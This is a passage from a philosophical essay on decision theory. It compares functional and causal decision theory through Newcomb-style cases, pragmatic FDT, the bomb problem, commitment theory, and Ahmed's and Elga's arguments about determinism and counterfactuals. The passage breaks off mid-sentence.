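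The heuristic is easiest to apply to predictors who aren't copies. The agent can imagine how an experienced interviewer would have judged a two-boxer and settle on a weight of 0.9 or 0.6 without comparing any algorithms. This may be easy only because she isn't imagining anything impossible. Williamson says he imagines Hobbes squaring the circle in a "minimal, vague, unspecific way", much as he would imagine a real geometrical construction. The agent is probably imagining a possible person like herself who takes both boxes. That is the contingent reading, which gave her no reason to cooperate with a twin whose function developed independently.

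In Schwarz's blackmail case, the heuristic works equally well whether the agent supposes that her function returns "refuse" or that she refuses the threat in front of her. As with relevance logic, she needs some other reason to act on the first supposition.

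## Practical substitutes and the charge of shifting the goalposts

An agent who decides by a rule of thumb doesn't need her judgements about impossible cases to be true. Some of FDT's defenders go further and drop impossible cases altogether, replacing the counterpossible with something an agent can calculate or test. A decision theorist sympathetic to FDT proposed the most developed of these substitutes, pragmatic FDT, in 2026. It reproduces FDT's verdicts better than most other reformulations. But a critic can still ask whether it is the same theory, and whether its defenders are still answering the question FDT was meant to answer.

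### Matching by relabelling

A pragmatic FDT agent looks for processes in the world that do the same thing as her own decision process once you relabel the inputs and outputs. Let f be the function from her situations to her choices, and let g be the function that some other process computes. A relabelling φ pairs inputs of f with inputs of g, and outputs of f with outputs of g, in such a way that you can also translate back. The two processes match if, for every input x that φ covers,

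g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

You get the same result whether you translate her situation and then run the other process, or run her process and then translate her choice. The agent then takes four steps.

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what it is worth. This is her default.
2. She searches for relabellings that probably match her decision process to something in the world.
3. For each one, she finds the policy (a choice for every situation) with the best expected payoff, assuming that her policy also sets the matched process. She weights this payoff by the probability that the match is real. For the remaining probability, she assumes that the world ignores her policy, as CDT would.
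4. She adopts the best of these policies if it beats her default. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

MacAskill's two calculators match easily under a relabelling that keeps the inputs the same and adds or removes a minus sign in the output, so nobody has to decide what the minus sign means. This also helps with his worry that FDT's advice would depend on how we interpret a predictor's simulation. The agent only has to know which final state of the simulation leads the predictor to fill the box, which is a physical fact. She can ignore chance resemblances to the US economy unless someone shows her how to benefit from one.

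A relabelling may match two processes in only some cases. Two negotiators from the same culture may respond to a low offer in the same way and have little else in common. To test whether a match is real, the agent can compare the processes' code, or give both many different inputs and look for one where they diverge. If someone claims to be a good predictor, the agent can run randomised trials to check whether the forecasts depend on people's reasoning or only on a trait correlated with it.

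### Pragmatic FDT in the test cases

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulated the agent's decision process, and the agent is certain of this. Before she deliberates, she thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. CDT recommends taking both boxes, which it values at $500,000 + $1,000 = $501,000. If her policy also determines what the simulation does, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000, so she takes one box.

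Taken literally, the recipe goes wrong if she already knows what she will do. An agent who is sure that she will take one box is also sure that the box is full. CDT then values two-boxing at $1,001,000, which beats $1,000,000, and step 4 sends her back to CDT. The repair is to value CDT's act under the match as well. If the match is real, two-boxing is worth only $1,000. Let m be the probability that it is real. One-boxing is then better by $999,000 with probability m and worse by $1,000 with probability 1 − m, so she should take one box whenever m is above 0.001. (This agrees with the earlier threshold of 0.5005 for r, since a forecast that ignores her will still match her choice half the time.)

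With such a low threshold, the proposal's conclusion about human predictors looks wrong. Its author imagines a perceptive person with a good instinct for who will take one box. He grants that the agent's decision process is really connected to this person's forecast, but expects that the agent will usually take both boxes. Yet if there is even a one-in-ten chance that the person has read the agent correctly, one-boxing is worth $99,000 more than two-boxing.

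When the predictor checks a gene, the only useful match would be between the agent's choice and her gene. She could confirm this match only by seeing the gene change with her decision, and it doesn't. She therefore follows CDT and takes both boxes, and she smokes in the smoking lesion problem for the same reason. She cooperates with a twin who computes her function, even if the twin's species developed it independently, because a match doesn't require a shared history. FDT gives the same verdicts in all four cases.

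The definition of a match doesn't produce these verdicts on its own. A relabelling need only cover the behaviour that matters for the decision, so it may cover a single situation. Suppose the gene is perfectly correlated with two-boxing. If you pair "two-box" with having the gene and "one-box" with lacking it, the equation holds for this one situation. Or suppose the agent is about to cooperate with a stranger who is about to defect. They match under a relabelling that swaps "cooperate" and "defect". If the agent believed they matched in this way, she would expect the stranger to cooperate if she defected, so she would defect in the hope of getting $1,001,000.

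Testing on many inputs rules out these relabellings. The agent's choices differ between situations while her gene stays the same, and no reversible relabelling can pair one state of a gene with two choices. The swapped match with the stranger would probably fail in the next few games. So the verdicts depend on how many situations a match has to cover before the agent may rely on it, which the proposal leaves to human judgement and common sense.

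### Stopping before the contradiction

Pragmatic FDT is meant to work without a theory of impossible worlds. An agent who reasons for long enough from an option she doesn't take will reach a contradiction. The usual remedy is to describe a consistent world close to ours. Pragmatic FDT instead stops the agent before she reaches the contradiction, by fixing in advance her formal system, which function counts as hers, and how much evidence a match requires. On this account, CDT's interventions do something similar. They cut the act off from its causes, so the agent never has to explain how she came to perform it.

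The pragmatic agent replaces her own policy with a new one, replaces the simulation's policy with a translated version of it, and calculates the payoff. There are possible worlds where she and the simulation both run that policy, so she isn't supposing anything impossible. This protects her from misleading proofs because she never adds "my function returns two-boxing" to axioms that already imply the opposite. Limiting the length of her reasoning wouldn't be enough, because in the five-and-ten problem the misleading proof can be shorter than the correct one.

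Kocurek's agent could have done the same by supposing that "the function my twin and I both run" returns "defect". But she had no rule for choosing that description over one that matched her with the lesion. Pragmatic FDT's rule is to use the matches you can build and test. This rule is rough, but it gives a way to decide what to hold fixed, which the graph, the logics and the impossible worlds all left to somebody's judgement.

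The author admits that some predictors can defeat his agent. One of them adds 100 to the payoff if she takes the option she ranks second. Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 9. She ranks A first, so taking B would earn the bonus. But once she counts the bonus, she ranks B first, and taking B no longer earns it. She always takes the option she ranks first, so she never gets the bonus. Her calculation accounts for her output and the simulation's, but this predictor responds to the ranking that produced the output. Any agent who always takes her top-ranked option would fail too, so this is a limit on the method rather than a reason to prefer CDT.

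### Logical induction

Another substitute keeps the mathematical supposition but treats it as uncertain. A logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time, doesn't immediately assign probability 1 to everything that follows from its axioms. This partly answers Schwarz's objection that an agent who is certain of arithmetic must also be certain of what δ returns. An agent who reasons like a logical inductor can give each output a positive probability before she finishes calculating δ, condition on either one, and compare the results.

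Researchers who hoped to base FDT on this method acknowledge that it has so far given them only a kind of evidential conditional, which behaves more like FDT in some problems but not in general. In the gene case, an agent who conditions on δ's output takes one box, as she would under updateless EDT, if the inductor has learned that functions like hers return one-boxing mostly in people without the gene.

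The method also stops working once the agent has proved what δ returns, since every other output should then have probability zero. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* looks for a decision theory that copes with this while "fully respecting logic", meaning that the agent gives probability 1 to whatever she has proved and 0 to whatever she has refuted. It calls for a more principled reason before letting an agent be loose about logic. In pragmatic FDT, by contrast, the agent sets aside what she can prove about her own output while she compares policies.

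### Contaminated worlds

The web essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* proposes to use explosion instead of preventing it. It takes the false sum that Yudkowsky and Soares use as an example and shows how many things "6288 + 1048 is not 7336" could mean. If we take the statement literally, we can subtract 6288 and 1048 from each side and conclude that 0 is not 0. Perhaps addition has a single exception for these two numbers, in which case the result of a longer sum depends on how we group its terms. Perhaps "+" means subtraction, or "1048" names another number. Or perhaps we write everything to the right of the equals sign in base 16, where the answer would be 1CA8. The supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing is open to the same range of interpretations, and we have no instructions for choosing among them.

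The essay suggests avoiding the choice. If FDT actually recommends one-boxing, anyone who supposes that it recommends two-boxing can prove everything, including 0 = 1. The essay calls the supposed world contaminated. If mathematics is consistent, nobody can prove 0 = 1 from the true supposition. So if we could recognise and discard the contaminated worlds, only FDT's actual recommendation would be left.

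*Contaminated Worlds Theory* acknowledges several obstacles. FDT has no axioms yet, failing to find a contradiction doesn't show that there is none, and results by Gödel and Turing limit what any general test could establish. The author thinks the idea probably won't work.

Even a perfect test would leave a deeper problem, because it would show what a decision function returns, not what it should return. If a function always returns two-boxing, the world where it does so is the clean one, however much money that costs.

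Building the test into the function doesn't help. Suppose a program first looks for a proof that its returning two-boxing would imply 0 = 1, and returns one-boxing if it finds one. If PA proved that the program doesn't return two-boxing, the program would find the proof it was looking for and return one-boxing. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the program doesn't return two-boxing, and the program returns one-boxing. If the program had first looked for a contradiction in one-boxing, by the same argument it would have returned two-boxing. In both cases, the program's choice is the same whatever the boxes contain.

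### What a restatement can change

The charge of shifting the goalposts is that FDT's defenders answer an objection by changing the theory, then credit the new version with the old one's successes. They could change what FDT's conditional means, what the theory recommends, or which question it answers, but only some of these changes would justify the charge.

Giving the conditional a new meaning is usually harmless. Critics said that the impossible supposition had no clear content, so they can hardly object to replacing it with one that does. Anyone who makes the replacement concedes that the critics were right about the original. The pragmatic FDT proposal accepts this, and attributes the faults to the formulation rather than the underlying idea.

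Changes in the recommendations matter more. Updateless EDT recommends taking one box when the predictor checks a gene, and the contingent reading recommends defecting against the independent twin. If these verdicts are better than FDT's, then FDT was wrong about those cases, and its verdicts on them can't count in favour of the new theory.

The change is easy to miss when a defender claims a verdict that the stated theory doesn't imply. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, argues that in Parfit's hitchhiker, FDT agents pay the driver and live while CDT and EDT agents die in the desert. It grants that an ordinary driver can't read anyone's source code but says that people constantly leak information about the rules they follow. A reader answered that such a driver isn't running the agent's algorithm, so FDT doesn't recommend paying her. The reader thinks many of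 the interesting problems need only a "spirit of FDT", which nobody has formalised well. If the reader is right, the survival argument supports some other theory, perhaps one that counts partial matches with the agent's algorithm.

The third change is to the question being answered. That question may be which act is rational for you now, which commitment you would have done well to make, or how you should design an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares subtitled their paper "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality". Levinstein and Soares introduce EDT and CDT as the leading theories of "rational action" and offer FDT as a theory that escapes the counterexamples to both. Both papers therefore present FDT as a rival answer to the first question.

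### The bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents a case that clearly shows the difference between these questions. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb, and if you take Left you will burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you. If she predicted that you would take Right, she put the bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she put nothing there. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict your actions again.

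CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if your function returned Left, the simulation would have returned Left too and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates a principle that any decision theory should respect. The principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, is that you should take the best option when you are certain what each one will bring you.

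Demski replied that we should evaluate the choice using the probabilities that define the problem, as they stand before you see the bomb. A function that returns Right costs you $100. If burning to death is as bad for you as losing D dollars, a function that returns Left costs you D dollars once in 10²⁴ cases, which is better on average when D is less than 10²⁶. On this view, your complaint when you see the bomb is like a gambler's complaint that a very good bet lost. Demski also thinks that nobody should pose a decision problem without a reliable way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they deal with that whole process.

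MacAskill considers this standard implausible. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches, then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. By your old probabilities, he says, the best choice is avocado. Demski answers that the old probabilities should evaluate a rule that takes your new information into account. By those probabilities, the rule "choose whichever I turn out to like" does better than "choose avocado", so you choose hummus. For sandwiches, choosing the best rule in advance and choosing the best act afterwards lead to the same choice. In the bomb case they don't, because the predictor responds to what you would do in a situation you almost certainly won't reach.

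A reader of MacAskill's post noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulated person sees. If she sees an empty Left box, your function can return Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one. The predictor then predicts Left and leaves the box empty. In the rare case where the predictor is wrong, you see the bomb, take Right and pay $100. FDT recommends taking Left and burning only if the simulated person also sees the bomb.

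With that detail settled, FDT's defenders aren't changing its recommendation when they accept that you should take Left. MacAskill quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that their agent follows her calculation "even if that means imagining worlds in which her observations were different". The dispute is over whether Demski's defence answers MacAskill's question. The defence shows that a function that returns Left is a good one to have before the predictor begins, whereas MacAskill wants to know what you should do once you're in front of a bomb.

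MacAskill explains the difference with chess. Checkmate wins the game, but a good player also follows advice such as not bringing the queen out too early. That advice can be excellent without defining what it is to win. CDT and EDT are meant to define what makes an act right. If FDT instead identifies the best procedure to run, it is "not playing the same game", and it is odd to compare the three as rivals. MacAskill adds that none of the three would be the best procedure to run, because people do better with quick rules of thumb. And in a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake, you would want your daughter to follow something else.

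Yudkowsky and Soares would call that world unfair. They claim that FDT does best in fair problems, where only the agent's behaviour matters, but MacAskill points out that they can't define this class precisely. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends the restriction with an argument from symmetry. In Newcomb's Revenge, a predictor pays you $1,000,000 if you would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and you can pick up another $1,000 either way. The CDT agent gets $1,001,000 and the FDT agent gets $1,000. In the mirror image of this problem, the predictor pays people who would take one box, so the amounts are reversed. If we give both problems the same weight, they cancel out, and only fair problems can show which theory is better.

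A reader objected that Newcomb's problem is unfair by a causal theorist's standards, because it penalises people for taking the more useful option. MacAskill similarly thinks scoring the theories by expected payoff begs the question, since they disagree about how to calculate it. Counting money avoids this difficulty, but a causal theorist can agree that FDT agents end up richer and still deny that they acted rationally.

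### A theory of commitments

Another proposal from 2026 renames the subject commitment theory, accepting that FDT answers a different question. It starts from the point, accepted by all sides, that you should bind yourself to refuse blackmail if you can do so before a good predictor decides whether to threaten you. The same goes for paying the driver in the desert. You could then make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. A person who has made this commitment refuses the blackmailer and takes Left in the bomb case. She can agree with MacAskill that taking Left is irrational and still do it out of loyalty to her past self.

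This makes FDT's strangest verdicts much easier to understand without requiring anyone to believe that choices affect the past, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are rational. Schwarz uses "binding" for a commitment that turns your future self into an automaton. The automaton carries out a plan without making a decision, so we can't infer from its behaviour what somebody who is still deciding ought to do.

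Resoluteness, which means sticking to a plan even when it conflicts with your present preferences, lies between binding yourself and starting afresh. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some of them rest on a distinction between evaluating an act and evaluating a way of deliberating, together with the claim that it is rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating. FDT's defenders need a similar step to get from a good commitment to a rational act. MacAskill rejects this step. On his alternative, Global CDT, you evaluate acts, characters and rules separately by their expected results. Defecting can then be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

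The commitment reading also doesn't resolve the original difficulty about counterfactuals. You still have to work out what would happen if you made a given commitment, and the answers differ in the same way as on the contingent reading. If you reason causally, you won't commit to cooperating with an independent twin, and if you treat the commitment as evidence, you will commit to abstaining from smoking. The proposer recognises that the choice of counterfactuals is a separate matter, and he doesn't accept the commitment framing in the end, because he thinks FDT's defenders are closer to the truth about rationality.

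One objector from the same tradition thinks the new name gives up too much. The objector says these theories were meant to provide an account of rationality on which you should always do what is rational, without having to force your future self to be irrational. Giving up the word "rational" before anyone has shown that no such account exists would, on this view, abandon the project. The objection partly supports the critics, since it treats the move from acts to commitments as a change of subject.

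### Ordinary theory-building

A defender can reply that theories often start out vague, and that making them precise isn't cheating. Demski says FDT was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories from MIRI, so its vagueness was partly deliberate. He considers updateless decision theory a more concrete member of the family. It picks the policy with the highest expected value under the agent's initial probabilities. He says this is well defined for a single player whose problem you can draw as a tree of moves and chance events, at least when there is no uncertainty about mathematics.

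CDT has a similar history. Its supporters have stated it using counterfactuals, imaging and interventions on a graph, and nobody accuses them of abandoning the theory each time they restate it. MacAskill notes that CDT's causal probabilities needn't be interpreted as counterfactual. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* even uses "CDT" for any decision theory that relies on counterfactuals, whether physical or logical, which would make FDT a version of CDT.

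The comparison helps pragmatic FDT the most. The standard versions of CDT differ over what the causal conditional means, but they all recommend taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and evaluate the individual act. Pragmatic FDT likewise changes the meaning of the conditional and keeps FDT's verdicts in the four test cases. Its verdict on blackmail is less clear. Its proponent says that the agent falls back on CDT when someone tries to extort money by predicting her, and a CDT agent pays. Yet he also says that an FDT agent refuses to pay a similar extortionist, and he defends her refusal by appeal to her policy rather than the act itself.

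The comparison does little to help commitment theory, because no restatement of CDT has asked people to stop calling its recommendations rational. It is also hard to apply to a 2017 suggestion by one of MIRI's correspondents that existing decision theories aren't wrong but are "unable to correctly formalize problems in which there are high-performance predictors". On his view, FDT turns an ambiguous game into one that game theorists and causal modellers can solve by their usual methods. That would be useful, but it would make FDT a way of describing problems, which a causal theorist could use without changing her decision rule.

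The umbrella reply also undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT gets more than CDT in Newcomb's problem and more than EDT in the smoking lesion. The claim doesn't hold for the whole family, because some theories under the umbrella abstain from smoking and others defect against the independent twin. A defender has to choose one theory from the family, accept its verdicts in every case, and say whether those verdicts are about what to do now or what sort of agent to be.

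## Causal decision theory in a deterministic world

Causal decision theorists say that CDT needs no impossible suppositions, because a person in front of two boxes could take either one box or both. Yudkowsky and Soares object that if the laws of nature are deterministic, the laws and the distant past together settle everything an agent does, so only one of her options is compatible with them. A CDT agent who asks what would happen if she took another option then seems to be supposing something impossible, as an FDT agent does. The objection is partly right, because determinism causes trouble for CDT and some repairs use impossible worlds, but none of the repairs requires mathematics to be different.

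### The charge of impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a CDT agent who has just taken both boxes against a perfect predictor and is leaving with $1,000. He will say that if he had taken one box, he would have left with nothing. He imagines his act changing while the contents of the box stay the same, so he is describing a perfect predictor who makes a mistake. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar complaint about the twin case. CDT changes the agent's act and keeps the twin's fixed, although the two acts are logically connected, so one can't change without the other.

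Yudkowsky and Soares think this way of imagining things can lead to bad decisions. In a version of Death in Damascus where Death predicts the agent perfectly, suppose somebody offers her a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict the coin, so tossing it to choose a city would give her a 50% chance of surviving, which is worth $1,000,000 to her. If she follows CDT, she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she calculates as if she already had at least a 50% chance of surviving in one of the cities. She therefore refuses the coin, although she knows that she will die without it. Schwarz answers that most causal decision theorists wouldn't agree that CDT gets cases like this wrong.

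The charge of relying on impossible suppositions applies to both causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), even in problems without predictors. A deterministic agent can take only one action, just as a function can have only one output for a given input, and each theory requires its agent to suppose otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any principled objection to the idea that FDT agents control their function's output is equally an objection to the idea that deterministic CDT agents control their acts.

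### What a causal decision theorist holds fixed

In the draft that Schwarz refereed, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that in CDT we imagine the agent's act changing while her decision function's behaviour stays fixed. Schwarz asks, "Who says that?" He would have thought that when we consider what would happen if you took one box, we imagine your decision function returning one-boxing. He says that Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's versions of CDT certainly don't use impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary options, and that even Pearl's plausibly doesn't.

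This reply works if "your decision function" means whichever function you run, as it does on Kocurek's contingent reading. If the phrase names the function δ, the scenario is as impossible as the one FDT requires. The contingent reading was a problem for FDT because it left an independent twin's choice unchanged. A causal decision theorist wants that choice to stay unchanged, so she can accept this reading. She can also say that a predictor who has never been wrong could still make a mistake.

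In reply to the charge about determinism, Bentham's Bulldog says that CDT holds fixed how things depend causally on your act, but not the initial conditions of the universe. CDT therefore never requires considering a case where the initial conditions determine one act and you take another. He adds that even if CDT did require some counterpossibles, FDT would be worse off, because it also requires an account of how other algorithms would behave in them.

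But CDT tells you to hold fixed whatever your act doesn't affect, which seems to include both the initial conditions and the laws. To avoid the impossible case, you have to let one of them vary, although you can't affect either. This usually makes no difference to what you should do, but the philosopher Arif Ahmed designed bets for which it does.

### Small miracles and a bet on the laws

Lewis chose to let the laws vary. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* explains the background with an example from Frank Jackson. Fred stands on the edge of a roof, then steps back down. You say that if he had jumped, he would have died. Someone replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so if he had jumped, he would have lived. Lewis called the second kind of conditional backtracking, because it changes the past to explain how the if-clause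 came about. He argued that only the first kind, which keeps the past as it was, tells us about causes and effects.

Under determinism, though, the past and the laws imply that Fred doesn't jump. Lewis's solution is that the nearest world in which he jumps matches ours until shortly before the jump. Then something tiny happens that our laws don't allow, perhaps in a few of his neurons, and he jumps. Lewis called this tiny event a small miracle. That world has slightly different laws, which the event doesn't break, so nothing impossible has occurred.

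Causal decision theory runs into trouble when you bet on the laws themselves. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, retell a case that Ahmed published in 2013. (This is Timothy Luke Williamson, not the Timothy Williamson who defends vacuism.) Suppose you are a scientist finishing a paper on whether a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. You are almost certain that it does. You can endorse L or deny it, and you care only about being right, which has utility 1, while being wrong has utility 0. Obviously, you should endorse L.

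Suppose that your credence in L is 0.99 and that, whether or not L is true, you think you are equally likely to endorse it or deny it. The small-miracle account then gives these results:

| What is actually the case | Probability | If you endorsed L | If you denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and you endorse it | 0.495 | 1 | 1 |
| L is true and you deny it | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| L is false | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

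In the first row, you endorse L and you are right. If you had denied it, there would have been a small miracle, so L would have been false and you would still have been right. In the second row, you deny L and you are wrong. If you had endorsed it, there would again have been a miracle, so L would have been false and you would still have been wrong. The third row assumes that if L is false, it would have been false whatever you did, so you are right only if you deny it. Endorsing L is therefore worth 0.495 and denying it 0.505, so under CDT you should deny a theory that you are 99% sure is true.

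Learning more about what you will do doesn't make endorsing L better than denying it. If you are 99% sure that you will endorse L, endorsing it is worth 0.9801 and denying it 0.9901. The gap is 0.01, your credence that L is false, however sure you are of what you will do. Without the assumption about the third row, the gap can shrink to zero, but denying L is never worse than endorsing it.

Letting the past vary instead solves this case. The philosophers Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr hold that if you had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been slightly different. Dorr points out that the differences would be highly specific, such as in the exact arrangement of some atoms, and he doesn't find such differences absurd.

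Williamson and Sandgren answer with a case in which you bet on history. You are certain of determinism and almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state, and you have to endorse or deny the claim that it was. If the past varies with your act, the same reasoning as before permits you to deny the claim. Dorr's view may fit how people talk about the past, but that doesn't make it sensible to bet against what you believe.

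### A bet on the past

Another of Ahmed's cases is harder, because the agent knows which option the laws and the past determine. In the version in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020), you choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the actual universe was in a certain state at some past time and that its laws are L. You know that if P is true, you are determined to take Bet Two, and if P is false, you are determined to take Bet One.

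| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet One | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet Two | win $2 | lose $10 |

You can't affect P, and Bet One pays more than Bet Two whether P is true or false. CDT therefore recommends Bet One, for the same reason it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But you take Bet One only if P is false, so anyone who takes it loses $1, whereas anyone who takes Bet Two wins $2.

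P is about the actual past and laws, so supposing that you act differently doesn't change whether it is true. A small miracle would let you take Bet One in a world with different laws, but the bet is on the laws of this world. Under CDT, you therefore evaluate Bet One as if it would win you $10, although you know that you won't actually win it.

Sandgren and Williamson's example of Simone makes the mistake more obvious. Simone is 99% sure of a proposition H about the past, and she is offered a bet that wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and costs her $10 if it is false. She knows that H and the laws together determine that she won't bet. If she holds her credence in H fixed, the bet seems to be worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. But if she takes the bet and the laws hold, then H is false and she loses $10.

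Some causal decision theorists reply that these aren't real decisions. Howard Sobel argued that an agent in such a case can't consistently think that both options are open. But if determinism is true, only one option is ever compatible with the past and the laws of nature, so his argument may imply that no one ever makes a real decision. In James Joyce's more careful version, an agent who describes her problem so that each state of the world settles her act is only finding out what she will do. She can still make a real decision about whether to carry an umbrella, since she needs to consider only whether it will rain.

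Sandgren and Williamson don't see why caring about a deterministic hypothesis should make a decision no longer a decision. They also describe a case in which each state rules out only one of three options.

| | P, which rules out A | Q, which rules out B | R, which rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Whichever state is actual, you have a choice between two options, so Joyce and Sobel can't deny that you face a decision. If you are confident enough that P is true, CDT recommends A. But A gets you 100 only in a state where you can't take it, so taking A always gets you nothing, while taking B or C always gets you 10.

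### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no suppositional theory can deal with all these bets, so a causal decision theorist can't deal with them all by finding a better account of counterfactuals. He calls a theory suppositional if the value of an option is its expected value on the supposition that you take it. Supposing an option can change your probabilities in any way, as long as they still obey the rules of probability and make it certain that you take the option. EDT is suppositional, and so are the standard versions of CDT, whether they use counterfactuals or imaging.

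Elga asks for the right verdict in two cases. Let D be the claim that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws, and suppose you think D is more likely than not. In one case, you can raise your hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D. You care only about being right, so you should raise it.

The other case resembles Newcomb's problem. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You get M if H is true, and a bonus of T if you keep your hand down. If M is $1,000,000 and T is $1,000, these are the payoffs from Newcomb's problem. You can't affect H, so a causal decision theorist should keep her hand down and collect the bonus.

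No suppositional theory gives both verdicts. The following proof is slightly simplified. Let r be the probability of D on the supposition that you raise your hand, and let k be its probability on the supposition that you keep it down.

1. When you bet on the laws, raising your hand is worth r and keeping it down is worth 1 − k. So r must be greater than 1 − k.
2. If you raise your hand and D is true, H is true. So on the supposition that you raise it, the probability of H is at least r.
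3. If you keep your hand down and D is true, H is false. So on the supposition that you keep it down, the probability of H is at most 1 − k.
4. In the case about 1900, you should keep your hand down however small the bonus is compared with M. So H can't be more probable on the supposition that you raise your hand than on the supposition that you keep it down.
5. So r is at most 1 − k, which contradicts step 1.

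Elga also proves that the agent can't follow CDT's instruction to hold fixed everything her act doesn't affect. Suppose that D has probability q and H has probability h, whichever option she supposes. When she supposes that she raises her hand, H is true wherever D is true, so h is at least q. When she supposes that she keeps it down, H is false wherever D is true, so 1 − h is at least q. Adding these gives 2q ≤ 1, so she can't hold both probabilities fixed if she thinks D is more likely than not. This makes the difficulty with Bentham's Bulldog's reply precise.

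The proof assumes that the agent has the same probabilities in both cases, but an agent who takes account of her own deliberation might not. In the case about 1900, as she becomes confident that she will keep her hand down, she also becomes confident that H is false, provided she still believes D. A theory whose suppositions respond to such changes might avoid the contradiction. The small-miracle account doesn't avoid it, because it recommends denying the laws, or at best permits it, however confident the agent is about what she will do.

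Elga sorts the possible responses by which assumption they give up. You could say that your choice does influence the laws, perhaps because laws are just summaries of what happens, but then it is no longer obvious that you should bet on what you believe. You could follow Dorr in letting the past vary and accept the odd verdict about 1900, on the grounds that hardly anybody cares about such things. Or you could look for a theory that isn't suppositional. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory is one, and it gives both of Elga's verdicts, but it faces other counterexamples.

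### Keeping both the laws and the past

Williamson and Sandgren want CDT to hold both the laws and the past fixed. They start from dependency hypotheses, Lewis's term for full specifications of how the things you care about do and do not depend on your act. In the bet on L, they say, the natural hypotheses are L and not-L. If L is true, you win by endorsing it and lose by denying it, and if L is false, the reverse holds. With a credence of 0.99 in L, endorsing it is worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01. They still need an account of counterfactuals that gives these results.

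One of their solutions adds impossible worlds. Nolan observed that determinism seems to force us to change the past, change the laws, or give up the idea that we could have done otherwise. Impossible worlds let us consider a world with our laws and our past in which you do something that they rule out. For this to work, some impossible worlds have to be nearer to ours than any possible world where you act differently, so Williamson and Sandgren reject the principle that impossible worlds are always further away than possible ones.

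They also need a rule to limit the impossibility. Suppose you endorse L and ask what would have happened if you hadn't. A world where you both endorse L and don't endorse it resembles ours in one more respect than a world where you simply don't, and you still win in the contradictory world. To exclude such worlds, they count a world as further from ours the more impossible facts and events it contains. The nearest worlds then contain one impossibility, at the moment of your choice, and otherwise resemble possible worlds as closely as they can.

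Their other solution is for people who don't believe in impossible worlds. Scientists who debate the laws are debating the laws of the actual world, not the laws of the world as it would have been if they had acted differently. So we can read the bet as a bet on L@, the proposition that L is true in the actual world. If L is true in the actual world, L@ would still have been true if you had denied it, even though a small miracle would have made L itself false. You therefore win by endorsing L@ exactly when L@ is true.

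This approach has drawbacks too. You have to give L@ a probability such as 0.99, even though it is true either in every possible world or in none. Ahmed could also insist that his bet is on L, not on L@. Williamson and Sandgren answer that such a bet isn't a coherent decision, because how your winnings depend on your act would itself depend on your act. But Elga argues that, given his second proof, probably no set of dependency hypotheses represents both of his cases properly. He takes this as a reason either to deny that the cases are genuine decisions or to look beyond suppositional theories.

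Both solutions also make the bet on the past a worse problem for CDT. Once P stays fixed whatever you do, CDT clearly recommends Bet One, which always loses. Referring to the actual world also allows an even stranger bet, which costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays you $100 if you actually don't. CDT recommends taking it as long as you are less than about 91% sure that you will. Williamson and Sandgren accept that these are counterexamples to CDT as it stands and need a further repair to handle them.

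Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, also wants to keep the laws and the past. He points out that two conditionals seem true: if you had chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws, and if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. If the laws are deterministic, standard accounts have to reject at least one of them. Gallow offers a semantics on which both are true.

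The laws and the initial conditions together imply what you actually chose. If we can combine the then-clauses of the two conditionals and draw conclusions from them, it follows that if you had chosen differently, you would have chosen as you did. Anyone who accepts both conditionals has to block this inference, and can do so by letting the supposed situation be impossible or by not allowing then-clauses to be combined.

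Schwarz had already worried about the second way in 2014, when he suggested a similar response to Ahmed. As Williamson and Sandgren report, he asked how we could calculate the value of an option if we can't combine its counterfactual consequences, and he was unsure what value to give a contradictory outcome. These questions are serious because a decision theory has to add up the values of complete outcomes. If an agent accepts that she would win if she took an option, and also that the laws would hold if she took it, she still needs to know whether she may count on both together.

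### Ignoring what the laws rule out

The further repair comes from Sandgren and Williamson's earlier paper. They think Simone is right that she would win a car if she bet and H were true. Her mistake is to treat this as a reason to bet, because she knows that the laws don't allow that outcome. Their theory, selective CDT, has three steps. For each option, you find the dependency hypotheses under which taking that option would break the laws. You set those hypotheses aside and rescale your credence in the rest. Then you calculate the expected value as usual:

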